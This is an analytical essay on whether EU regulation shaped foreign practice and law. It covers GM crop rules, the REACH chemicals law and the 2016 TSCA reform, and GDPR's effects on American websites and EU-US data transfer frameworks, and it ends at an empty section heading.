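In May 2004 Monsanto deferred its years-long project to develop a wheat that tolerated its Roundup weedkiller, saying it saw better prospects in maize, cotton and oilseeds (Monsanto, 2004). One of its executives pointed out that North American farmers had cut their spring wheat acreage by nearly 25 percent since 1997 (The Western Producer, *Monsanto shelves GM wheat*, 2004). Wheat took up less than 1 percent of Monsanto's research budget (Down To Earth, *Rounded up*). According to the same article, many farmers had accepted GM maize and soya but opposed GM wheat because they feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it.

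The evidence does not show which of these two reasons mattered more, because a shrinking crop and hostile customers would both have reduced Monsanto's expected sales. But Gruère names the lack of full support from American and Canadian growers' associations, which were concerned about exports, as part of the cause. Argentina later acted on a similar concern when it licensed a drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020 but held back commercial sales until Brazil, its largest buyer, agreed to import it.

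The firm's choice described earlier helps to explain why farmers adopted GM soya but not GM flax or wheat. For a grain exporter, complying worldwide means growing no GM version, so the extension cost, c, is the benefit that farmers give up. The differentiation cost, D, is the cost of separating GM from conventional grain at every stage from seed to ship. P is the profit from Europe and, for wheat, from Japan too.

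| Crop | P | c | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flax | High, as Europe bought most exports | Low, as farmers had not begun to grow the GM variety | Very high under zero tolerance | The industry destroyed the GM variety |
| Wheat | High | Fairly low, as farmers had not begun to grow it | Very high | Monsanto shelved it |
| Canola (a type of rapeseed), 1995–97 | Moderate | Rising, as more farmers chose GM seed | Manageable while few farms grew it | Canada kept GM canola separate |
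| Maize | Small beside sales elsewhere | High, as many farmers used GM seed | High | Farmers kept planting it and lost European sales |
| Soya | High | High, as many farmers used GM seed | Low, as Europe had approved the main GM variety | Farmers kept planting and exporting it |

Exporters could still ship GM soya to Europe with a label during the halt in approvals, because the EU had already approved the main GM variety. The strict rule therefore cost them little. Kerr and Hobbs write that the halt effectively shut GM maize, canola and soya out of Europe, which is too sweeping for soya.

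Europe's restrictions also had more effect on GM crops that had not yet reached the market than on those already in use. By 1999 GM seed was common in American maize and soya fields, so abandoning it would have meant giving up something farmers were using. GM flax and GM wheat were still only prospects, and farmers lost much less when they were dropped.

The EU's zero tolerance for traces also affected the choice. Exporters can afford to run separate supply chains if an importer accepts small traces, and grain companies, food processors and supermarkets spent heavily on doing so. But if the importer accepts none, one careless seed grower can close the market to everyone, which makes separation almost impossible. In Bradford's terms, the EU's rule made flax non-divisible, although nothing about the plant itself had prevented farmers from growing two kinds.

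The formula leaves out that, in grain, no single firm bears all the costs. A company that sells GM seed earns money from each farmer who plants it, but losing an export market hurts every grower, including those who never bought the seed. Flax and wheat growers prevented this because they were organised and could put pressure on a single developer before its seed was on sale.

### Why Europe imports what it does not grow

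European farmers grow almost no GM crops but feed large quantities of them to livestock. Europe produces too little soya for its animals and imports most of what it uses from North and South America, where most soya is GM. According to Gruère, about 71 percent of the soya supply went into animal feed in the early 2000s.

European consumers see little of this. GM feed must be labelled, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate it need not be. Supermarkets that would not stock a labelled GM food can therefore sell pork from pigs raised on GM soya. In 2011, after the trouble with American soya, the EU also relaxed its zero tolerance for feed, though not for food, and it now accepts feed containing up to 0.1 percent of certain GM material still awaiting approval.

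Europe has thus been strictest about GM crops where strictness cost it least. Keeping them out of European fields cost farmers some possible savings, whereas refusing GM feed would have made meat and milk more expensive across the continent. Opponents of GM crops, including a coalition of breeders, farmers and food companies whose statement appeared in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, attribute their absence from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market. The law has also helped keep them out, since a 2015 directive lets national governments ban the planting of a GM crop even after the EU has approved it.

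### Did other governments follow?

By 2005 many governments had adopted strict laws on GM food. Gruère grouped countries by their approval and labelling rules. Brazil, China, Russia, Norway and Switzerland had mandatory approval and labelling that covered derived products, much as in the EU, but without its tracing requirements. Japan, Australia and South Korea required labels but allowed many exceptions. The United States, Canada, Argentina and South Africa left labelling voluntary for GM foods otherwise equivalent to ordinary ones. Big exporters of GM crops therefore mostly had lighter rules than big importers, with Brazil and China as the main exceptions.

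A classification from one year cannot show that the EU caused the strict laws elsewhere. Importing countries had their own worried consumers and less to lose from strict rules than exporters did. Gruère gives better evidence of European influence in poorer countries, where it delayed legislation. Some of them had adopted no GM rules at all, partly because they feared damaging exports to strict markets.

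Exporters who adapted to Europe's GM restrictions had little reason to lobby for the same rules at home, which is one way Bradford says foreign rules spread. Canadian flax growers had no domestic rivals selling GM flax, so a Canadian ban would have gained them nothing. Their government instead challenged the European restrictions at the WTO.

The EU and the U.S. sold into the same world market but regulated GM crops very differently. *Biopolitics in the EU and the U.S.* (Prakash and Kollman, 2003) attributes the difference to domestic politics. In Europe the issue developed like an environmental dispute, while American regulation stayed largely cooperative. This explanation fits the timing well, because trade pressure existed throughout, while European opposition was new in the late 1990s. Kerr and Hobbs are far more critical of the EU, but they too find that European opponents reached policymakers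 in a way that American ones did not. Domestic politics would also explain why Europe kept its zero tolerance for food despite losing a WTO case and despite the losses of its own flax buyers.

The explanation is weaker on what farmers and companies did. Canadian flax and canola growers had the same government and laws, yet the flax industry destroyed its GM variety while the canola industry tried to keep GM and conventional crops apart. Costs explain that difference better than politics does.

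Prakash and Kollman also saw signs that American rules might become stricter, closer to Europe's. They pointed to StarLink, a GM maize that American regulators had licensed only for animal feed and that turned up in human food in 2000, but acknowledged that no new statute or rule had followed. Congress did not pass a labelling law until 2016, after Vermont had passed its own. The federal law overrode state labelling rules and allows up to 5 percent accidental GM content in an ingredient, compared with 0.9 percent in Europe. It requires no approval before sale and no tracing. American rules have therefore moved only slightly towards Europe's.

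### Europe loosens part of its rule

Gene editing later led the EU to change its rules. Older GM crops usually contain a gene from an unrelated species, while an edited plant may have only a small change in its own DNA that conventional breeding could also have produced. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 GMO legislation covered organisms made with the newer editing techniques. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force in July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover edited plants until then.

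The regulation divides plants made with these techniques into two categories. Category 1 covers those that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, its grower and seller can treat it like a conventional one, although organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 covers the rest, which stay under the GMO rules with some adjustments. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), from the British agriculture ministry, compares the treatment of category 1 with England's 2025 precision breeding rules.

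European law has thus moved partly towards the American principle of judging the finished plant rather than the method used to make it. But plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, which reproduces the Parliament's announcement. These two traits dominate American maize and soya, so the trade problem that began in 1998 remains for the crops that caused most of it.

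The loosening looks only partly like a race to the bottom. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists farmers' competitiveness and lower dependence on imports among the regulation's aims. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) described the regulation as the model that the seed companies Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long sought. But a race to the bottom should produce a quick response to foreign competition, and Europe took a quarter of a century to change its law. It also kept the strict rules for the older kind of GM crop, in which it had fallen furthest behind.

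Enforcement was another reason for change. The zero tolerance depended on tests such as the one that found Triffid. If an edited plant has only a change that could also have occurred in nature, a border laboratory may be able to find the change but not prove how it arose. Officials would then have to rely on what the exporter told them. Critics of the new law object that category 1 plants will reach shops without labels or tracing, which is why Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe (SAFE) called them "invisible and undetectable".

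Six member states voted against the regulation in the Council, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council's minutes. Slovakia, one of the six, has since asked the EU's highest court to annul it, and a German organic plant-breeding association and other plaintiffs have sued in the lower court, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026. SAFE's (2026) account of the Slovak case relies on the 2018 ruling that edited plants count as GMOs. That argument has an obvious weakness, because the court was interpreting the 2001 legislation, which Parliament and the Council can amend. To win, the plaintiffs will probably need to show that the new regulation breaches the EU treaties, which include the precautionary principle. The courts have not yet ruled, and the Commission must still write the detailed verification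 rules before July 2028.

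## Did Europe's chemicals law change products and law in the United States?

American chemical companies faced a milder European rule than American maize growers did. REACH, which the EU adopted in December 2006, bans relatively few substances. It mainly demands information, and a company that supplies it can usually go on selling. *Jumping the Pond* (Sachs 2009) put the European chemical market at €537 billion a year, the largest in the world. Few big exporters could afford to leave it, but the market's size does not show that they changed what they sold at home or that Congress followed Europe's example.

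### How REACH works

Suppose an Ohio company ships 200 tonnes of a solvent a year to a paint factory in the Netherlands. Either the Dutch importer or a representative in the EU appointed by the Ohio company must register the solvent with the European Chemicals Agency. The registration file describes the solvent's properties, uses and toxicity, and larger tonnages require more tests. Companies that register the same substance share their data and the cost of any missing tests. Nobody may sell the solvent in the EU without a registration, a rule that officials summed up as "no data, no market". Substances already on sale had deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, with the earliest for the largest volumes and worst hazards.

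Evaluation follows registration. The agency checks whether files are complete, and national authorities look more closely at substances that worry them and can demand further tests.

Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. Once a substance is on the EU's authorisation list and a set date has passed, a company may use it only with permission for that specific use. To get permission, the company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable substitute exists. The first six substances went on the list in February 2011 (Heyen, 2012, *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*).

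To restrict a substance, officials must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The EU can then limit or ban it for everyone, including importers.

The American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), gave companies much less reason to find out whether their products were dangerous. The table compares its original and amended versions with REACH.

| | TSCA, 1976 | TSCA since 2016 | REACH |
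|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data on existing substances | The EPA could order tests only if it already had evidence of a risk | The EPA can order the tests it needs to assess a substance | Makers and importers must supply data above one tonne a year |
| New substances | A company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA acted | A company must wait for an EPA finding | A company must register first |
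| Limits on existing substances | The EPA had to show an unreasonable risk, weigh the costs and choose the least burdensome remedy | The EPA must show an unreasonable risk and may not count costs at that stage | Officials must justify restrictions, but companies must justify using substances that need authorisation |
| Stricter local rules | States could usually act if the EPA had not | EPA decisions override many new state rules on the same substance | Member states generally may not go further |

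### The asbestos ruling

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a phased ban on almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The law required the agency to support its rule with substantial evidence and choose the least burdensome remedy, and the court held that the EPA had not justified a ban over less drastic measures.

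The ruling weakened the whole law. Few chemicals have a worse record than asbestos, so if ten years of evidence could not support banning it, the EPA had little hope of banning anything else. According to Pasquier's 2022 Temple University dissertation, *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, the agency banned nine substances under TSCA before the ruling and none in the years after it. Later decisions weakened the law further by requiring the EPA to justify even early requests for data by their costs and benefits.

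Asbestos mostly disappeared from American products without a full federal ban. Workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, sued the manufacturers, and the cost of the lawsuits drove companies such as Johns-Manville into bankruptcy. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type that American companies still imported, until 2024, using powers it gained in the 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act.

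### The American campaign against REACH

The United States tried to stop REACH before the EU adopted it. In January 2002, officials of the George W. Bush administration met at the offices of the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the industry's main lobby, to plan a common strategy. The Commerce Department then circulated the ACC's estimate that testing would cost American firms $8 billion over a decade. Secretary of State Colin Powell signed a cable to embassies in every EU member state and 35 other countries, warning that American producers could lose tens of billions of dollars in exports. Diplomats also lobbied countries about to join the EU, such as Poland and Hungary, and urged exporters such as Brazil, India and Japan to object. Fourteen countries issued a joint statement asking the EU for a more "risk-based" approach.

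Pasquier gives several reasons why the campaign failed. Many Europeans resented it, and it may have hardened their support for the law. The United States never proposed a detailed alternative or filed a formal WTO complaint against REACH, although it began its WTO case over GM crops in May 2003, during the campaign. That same month, the EU invited foreign governments to comment online on its draft. It later changed parts of the draft and repeatedly defended the rest in the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade. By 2004, Japan and other critics were mostly disputing details rather than the whole law.

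The ACC told its members that the campaign had won significant concessions, so American pressure may have softened REACH without stopping it. A WTO case against REACH would probably have been harder to win than the one over GM crops, because REACH put the same duties on European manufacturers and the United States could not point to a backlog of applications that European officials had refused to decide.

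### Did American companies change their products?

Compliance cost more than the European Commission had expected, but not enough to drive large exporters away. The Commission had forecast €2.3 billion over 11 years, or about 0.05 percent of the industry's turnover, while industry-funded studies estimated up to €10 billion. According to Heyen, a 2012 review for the Commission put the cost of the first registration period alone at €2.1 billion. Large producers dominated that period, although 96 percent of the EU's chemical firms were small or medium-sized. By the last deadline, in May 2018, companies had filed almost 90,000 registrations for about 21,500 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency.

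Most of this spending changed no products. A company that has registered a solvent can sell the same solvent in Rotterdam and Cleveland. In the firm's choice described earlier, registration is mainly F, the fixed cost of staying in Europe. The company does not need to make a second version, so the differentiation cost hardly matters. It pays the extension cost only if it chooses to do the same testing for substances it does not sell in Europe.

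Authorisation and restriction give companies stronger reasons to reformulate, but authorisation has a large gap because it covers uses inside the EU and not imported articles. An American factory can therefore treat a metal part with a listed substance and ship the finished part to Europe, unless a separate restriction prohibits it. Uyesato and Bergkamp, two lawyers at Hunton & Williams, note in *Reformed TSCA and REACH* that a European manufacturer could even move production abroad and ship the goods back. This part of REACH in effect regulates how factories operate, and Vogel and Kagan would expect such a rule to spread poorly to other countries.

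Some companies did go further than they had to. According to Pasquier, Dow announced that it would use REACH as the basis for managing chemical risks throughout its global business. Pasquier argues that the law became the de facto standard for international chemical companies. That may be true of their paperwork and internal safety reviews, but Dow's announcement does not show how many products changed. Heyen could not find figures for the share of American production that REACH covered, because companies treat this as confidential. A rough calculation in the same article suggests that about €35 billion of the €584 billion in chemicals the United States produced in 2010 went to the EU, and that REACH applied to about half of that. By this estimate, REACH directly covered about 3 percent of American output.

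American companies reformulated products in this period, but often for domestic reasons. State bans on phosphates had already forced detergent makers to change their formulas. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, and many manufacturers changed products nationwide to avoid the label or a lawsuit. Walmart and other large retailers told their suppliers to reduce known hazards. A company that removed a suspect plasticiser from a baby bottle around 2008 could have been responding to any of these pressures, to REACH, or to worried parents. The evidence therefore supports a de facto effect of REACH on how large exporters test and document chemicals, but only a weak effect on what Americans buy.

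### Did safety data cross the Atlantic?

Sachs argued that REACH would change American regulation even if no company reformulated anything, because it would make companies produce safety data that the United States lacked. In 1994 government auditors estimated that the EPA had reviewed the risks of only about 2 percent of the chemicals already on sale when TSCA took effect. Only about 15 percent of new chemicals came with health and safety data, according to a later audit that Heyen cites. American officials, state legislators, retailers and campaigners could use the data produced for Europe, and manufacturers would find it harder to resist reform by claiming that nobody had shown a risk.

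The first part of this prediction came true. Uyesato and Bergkamp describe a large European database, much of which anyone in the United States can search. Its use to regulators is limited because the agency mostly publishes summaries, and the full test reports usually belong to the companies that paid for them. It also contains more information about how Europeans use and encounter a substance than about how Americans do.

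The political effect is harder to confirm. The EPA banned nothing under the old law between the first registration deadline in 2010 and the reform of 2016. Better data could help the agency show that a chemical was toxic, but the agency still had to compare a ban with every milder remedy. European test results play little part in Pasquier's detailed account of how Congress came to reform TSCA. European data probably helped American campaigners and retailers choose which substances to worry about, but there is no good evidence that it changed votes in Congress.

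### Why Congress reformed TSCA in 2016

Heyen examined whether complying with REACH had led American companies to lobby for similar law at home, and found that it had not, at least not yet. Chemical producers were not asking Congress for European provisions, even though the industry was global, Europe was a major export market and REACH applied to imports. The head of the soap makers' association advised legislators, "don't do what Europe did." Heyen concluded that the business case for such lobbying was too weak. The small share of output that REACH covered helps to explain why, since a company that had tested its exports for Europe would still have had to test everything it sold only in the United States under a similar American law.

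The ACC nonetheless published ten principles for reform in 2009, accepting that the EPA should review existing chemicals systematically and that companies should provide the data. It still opposed the bills that Democrats introduced in 2010, which would have made manufacturers prove that their chemicals were safe, and those bills failed. In 2013 one of their sponsors, Senator Frank Lautenberg, agreed a compromise with David Vitter, a Republican who had called a law modelled on REACH unacceptable two years earlier. Barbara Boxer, a senator from California, held up the compromise because she feared that it would override state laws. A revised version passed the House by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016.

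Little of the 2016 law's text imitates Europe's. Uyesato and Bergkamp write that Congress "did not attempt to mimic" REACH. The law has no general registration duty and no authorisation system. It requires the EPA to rank existing chemicals, examine the most worrying first and keep at least 20 evaluations under way. Chemicals the agency has not yet examined can stay on sale without any new data. Even the Democratic bills of 2010 did not propose an American version of REACH.

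Europe may still have influenced the reform, as Pasquier argues, by changing how much regulation American companies thought they could avoid. The best evidence for this is the timing. The ACC published its principles as its largest members were preparing for the first European registration deadline, and that year the head of the EPA, Lisa Jackson, linked the prospect of a new American law to commercial pressure from REACH. In 2014 the ACC's president urged Congress to act so that other countries would follow an American model when they rewrote their laws. On this view, industry accepted a milder law partly to keep a stricter one from becoming the world standard. Pasquier's account relies heavily on interviews with participants and also gives domestic politics a large role.

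The patchwork of state laws is a better-supported explanation, because it accounts for what industry got in return. Linda Fisher of DuPont told senators in 2013 that bans "State by State, chemical by chemical" made business uncertain. By 2015 companies were willing to pay the EPA higher fees if federal decisions overrode state ones. Some in Washington now propose a similar trade for state AI laws. The last long dispute in Congress was over how to word the override. In the final law, an EPA decision on a chemical blocks most new state rules on it, and states generally cannot impose new restrictions while the agency evaluates a high-priority chemical. Older state rules and Proposition 65 survived. Europe may also have contributed indirectly, since California and Maine passed broad laws on toxic chemicals in 2008, soon after REACH took effect.

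Industry also wanted a federal regulator that the public would trust. Under the old law, a company could not truthfully tell parents that independent scientists had reviewed the thousands of chemicals in everyday products. Retailers made their own decisions about chemicals instead, and the head of the American Cleaning Institute complained in 2011 that companies such as Walmart and Target were becoming regulators. This motive explains why industry agreed to give the EPA more power and money, when it could have asked Congress only to override the states. But the motive was not enough to win industry's support for the 2010 bills, which would also have created a more credible regulator. Industry rejected them because it thought their safety standard was too demanding.

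The most convincing explanation is that state laws gave companies a reason to bargain, and distrust of the industry made them willing to accept a stronger EPA. REACH added to the pressure by showing that a much stricter law was workable. Nobody can say whether Congress would have acted in 2016 without it. But the terms of the law came from bargaining within the United States, and REACH's de jure effect there was weak.

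### Countries that followed REACH more closely

South Korea adopted a law in 2013 known in the industry as K-REACH. It requires companies to register existing substances above one tonne a year and new ones above a tenth of a tonne. Turkey's 2017 regulation follows the European text in most details, including data sharing. Taiwan introduced a general registration duty in 2019. Russia and its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union approved a system based on the European model in 2017 but were slow to implement it. China adopted many elements of REACH and, according to Heyen, required more data on new chemicals than the EU did, but as of 2022 it had no general registration duty for existing ones.

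Trade explains much of the difference from the United States. South Korea and Taiwan depend on exports of electronics and other manufactured goods, and the makers of those goods have to answer European customers' questions about chemicals anyway. Both countries import more chemicals than they export, so part of the cost of registration falls on foreign suppliers. Turkey's economy is closely tied to the EU's. The United States had a $637 billion chemical market, a powerful domestic industry, and an existing law that companies and campaigners had organised around for decades. Pasquier adds that countries with a weaker record of environmental enforcement could meet public demand for stricter rules by adopting almost all of the European system.

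A study by the political scientist Katja Biedenkopf found that trade, learning from Europe and domestic politics all contributed to South Korea's decision to follow REACH closely. Pasquier also counts Canada and Japan among the countries that responded to REACH, though both preferred to rank chemicals and examine the worst first. Canada's inclusion is doubtful because it decided in 1999, seven years before the EU adopted REACH, to sort through the roughly 23,000 chemicals on its market. The American reform of 2016 looks more like the Canadian approach than the European one.

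### Where the two laws stand in 2026

Neither side is now moving towards the other. The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH, but The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported in August that nobody expected major changes soon. In June, EU negotiators instead agreed to loosen related rules on cosmetics, fertilisers and chemical labels, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026).

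In the United States, the EPA's power to charge companies fees under TSCA was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Republicans used the renewal to propose wider changes. A House draft from January would speed up the approval of new chemicals and narrow the concerns the EPA could raise about them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). It would give priority to chemicals that American security and supply chains need. The Senate's February draft was narrower, dealing mainly with the review of new chemicals, and would have extended the fees for 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026).

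These drafts would loosen American law without a matching change in Europe, and they respond more to industry complaints about slow EPA reviews than to competition with REACH. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress postponed the drafts as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's authority to collect fees only until 11 December 2026. In November, Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the rest of the law alone. Democrats, who opposed the House draft at a hearing in January 2026, take control of both chambers in January 2027.

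## Did Europe's privacy law become the world's standard?

Europe's rules on GM crops and chemicals apply to goods. A Canadian exporter could meet them whatever Canadian law required, so Canada gained nothing in Europe by changing its law. European privacy rules also restrict sending personal data to countries whose protections the EU finds too weak, which gives foreign governments a direct reason to legislate. Many people therefore treat the GDPR as the clearest case of the Brussels effect. The evidence of its influence is fairly good for foreign legislation, weaker for company conduct and weakest for American law.

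### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

The Data Protection Directive of 1995 already contained most of the GDPR's basic ideas. A company needed a legal reason, such as consent, to collect or use information about an identifiable person. People could see and correct what it held about them. Independent national authorities supervised compliance. But each member state wrote its own version of the rules, and fines were mostly small.

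The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and is stricter. A company that relies on consent must describe each way it intends to use a person's data and stop if the person withdraws consent. It generally cannot refuse service to people who decline uses that the service does not need. People can also have their data deleted when the company no longer needs it, or take a copy to a competitor. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

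The GDPR covers foreign companies in two situations. If a company has an office or subsidiary in the EU, the law covers data handling connected with that office's activities, even on servers elsewhere. If it has no EU office, the law still applies when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The law generally does not apply when both the business and the customer are outside the EU (Frankenreiter, 2022, *Cost-Based California Effects*). An American shop that gives a customer in Texas GDPR rights is therefore doing so voluntarily.

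### How the EU judges another country's law

Since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. A French retailer can then store its customer records in Japan as easily as in Germany. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's.

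A government can win easier access to Europeans' personal data for all its companies by passing a privacy law similar to Europe's, so it has a reason to copy Europe even if no exporter asks it to. The EU made no such offer for crops or chemicals. For example, it never offered to admit all Canadian flax if Canada adopted European approval rules.

Adequacy decisions give the EU limited leverage, because companies can still send data to countries that lack one. Most use standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved terms that bind the foreign recipient to European protections. The clauses cost money and carry legal risk, so adequacy is valuable, but few companies have to stop sending data without it.

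### Three agreements with the United States

The United States has no general privacy law, yet its companies store and process much of Europe's data. The Commission therefore recognized protection as adequate only at American companies that joined a special scheme. Under Safe Harbor, which began in 2000, a company publicly promised to follow a list of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish it for breaking the promise.

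In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where those agencies could get it. The case reached the Court of Justice, which annulled Safe Harbor in October 2015. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016, and the court annulled it in July 2020 in a second case involving Schrems. According to noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, both rulings rested on American surveillance laws and the lack of remedies in court (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026).

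The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. President Biden had earlier signed an executive order limiting surveillance and creating a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The court is part of the Justice Department, and the privacy group noyb objects that a president can change the order at any time.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. Because he sued directly instead of through a national court, he also had to show that the decision affected him personally (EU Law Analysis, 2025). On 3 September 2025 the court rejected his case on its substance. It found the review court independent enough and accepted that reviewing bulk surveillance afterwards could make up for the lack of prior approval. The judges considered American law as it stood in 2023, so they did not rule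 on later changes under President Trump. Fahey, in *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before The General Court in Latombe*, calls their approach light-touch scrutiny.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The Court of Justice, which struck down both earlier schemes, had not ruled by 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

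A new problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove an FTC commissioner without cause. EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection, and noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's 2023 decision. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework. In November, EU and US officials said the framework was safe. The Commission's representative argued that the ruling mainly affected its commercial part, not the limits on government surveillance. More than 3,700 companies and other organisations take part in the framework. Duball reports that Schrems's lawyers are drafting another challenge. The officials want to keep the framework and Schrems wants to end it, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence,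 but Schrems's side won the two previous cases.

European pressure did change some American rules. It led to the executive order and to the Judicial Redress Act of 2016, which lets citizens of approved countries sue federal agencies over some misuse of their records. But these changes mainly concern how the government treats foreigners' data. They did not give Americans a general privacy law, and the EU accepted promises from individual companies instead. After both annulments, most companies kept sending data under standard clauses. The threat to cut off the United States was never very credible, because stopping the flow would also have hurt European businesses.

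### What American websites gave American users

Bradford expected internet companies to follow European privacy rules worldwide because they could not easily separate European users from others. Frankenreiter tested this by tracking the privacy policies of 693 popular websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were run from outside the EU and popular in the United States, and the rest served users in Germany and Britain. Privacy policies do not always match what companies do, but a company that breaks its own policy risks punishment in both Europe and the United States.

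About half of the American policies gained at least 10 percent new text between April and July 2018, when the GDPR took effect, compared with about 6 percent in a similar period the previous winter. But 133 added no text, and only 66 changed as much as Google's and Facebook's did.

Much of the new text gave Americans no new rights. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone the same policy but gave only users in Europe the rights to see, correct and delete their data. Frankenreiter therefore had people read the policies of 150 randomly chosen American sites and score them on nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018 these sites met an average of 2.98 requirements for European users and 1.23 for American ones. Fifty-two sites met a majority of the requirements for Europeans, and only 10 did for Americans.

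Some sites did treat everyone alike, but among the 70 that had strengthened their policies, those with a larger share of European visitors were not significantly more likely to include Americans. Larger sites were more likely to do so, although they can spread the fixed cost of running two systems over more users. The estimated chance of a uniform policy was 23.5 percent for an online shop with 22 million monthly visitors, about 40 percent for a similar shop with 113 million, and about 81 percent for a dating or adult site with 22 million. Sites seem more likely to have wanted to reassure customers, or to persuade American politicians that no new law is needed, than to avoid the cost of running two systems. With only 70 sites, the estimates are rough.

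Evidence on online tracking suggests that the GDPR did change practice beyond its legal reach. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The sites sharply reduced their connections to outside companies that supply advertising and measurement tools, which can collect data about visitors. Sites that the GDPR did not legally bind also made fewer of these connections. The overall reduction was largest among less popular sites.

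These findings can both be true because the two studies measured different things. A site can limit the right of deletion to Europeans with one sentence in its policy. Removing a tracking tool removes it for everyone, unless the site pays to build and maintain a second version. Small sites can least afford a second version, which may be why they cut the most. In the terms used earlier, D is low for legal rights and higher for page design. But Dabrowski and colleagues, whose work Frankenreiter reviews, found that page design can be split too, with many websites setting cookies differently for European visitors and others.

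*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024), a more recent study, seems to contradict Frankenreiter. It compared the privacy policies that 177 firms used for American and European customers and found that 75 percent used the same policy for both. Having an office in the EU was the strongest predictor that a firm's American policy would include European protections. In *Catching Spills*, an interview published by NYU Law, Marotta-Wurgler suggested that European colleagues and in-house lawyers may persuade a company's American staff to take the GDPR seriously.

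An identical policy can reserve rights for Europeans, as Pinterest's did, or offer little to anyone, so the 75 percent figure does not mean that three quarters of firms gave Americans European rights. In Frankenreiter's hand-read sample, 92 of the 150 American sites gave Europeans no advantage, but at most 10 of those 92 met most of the requirements. Davis also said in the interview that many American policies still did not reflect the GDPR and that compliance was imperfect even in Europe. Both studies support a partial de facto effect but differ on its size, and the newer one gives more weight to what happens inside firms.

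### Extending, splitting and leaving

Companies responded in all the ways described earlier, and some combined them. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would offer the GDPR's main user rights to consumers worldwide. Google and Facebook also introduced new policies and privacy tools for all their users.

Facebook said it would use facial recognition only if users turned the feature on, but it was on by default for many Americans, while Europeans had to opt in. The FTC's complaint about this was part of a case that Facebook settled in 2019 for $5 billion.

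Facebook also reduced the number of people the GDPR could protect. Until 2018 its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary. Just before the law took effect, it moved about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to contracts with its American parent. It said that they would get the same privacy controls as Europeans, but they could no longer easily rely on European regulators. The change cost Facebook little, and let it offer those controls without the much larger penalties it could have faced if these users had stayed under Irish law.

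Amazon's American, British and German sites had essentially the same privacy policy until May 2018, when the company rewrote only the European versions. WhatsApp gave German users a detailed account of their new rights but left its American policy unchanged until 2020. Airbnb first offered data deletion to everyone, then limited it to "certain jurisdictions" in January 2019. A company that voluntarily extends a strict rule can withdraw it when the cost of extending it rises.

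When the GDPR took effect, some American news publishers, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, blocked visitors from the EU. Two months later, more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable there. Local papers had few European readers, and their advertisers wanted American ones, so the profit from serving Europe was smaller than even a modest compliance cost. USA Today instead gave Europeans a stripped-down site without its usual tracking. Both responses showed that websites can easily tell Europeans from other visitors.

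### Did other countries copy the GDPR?

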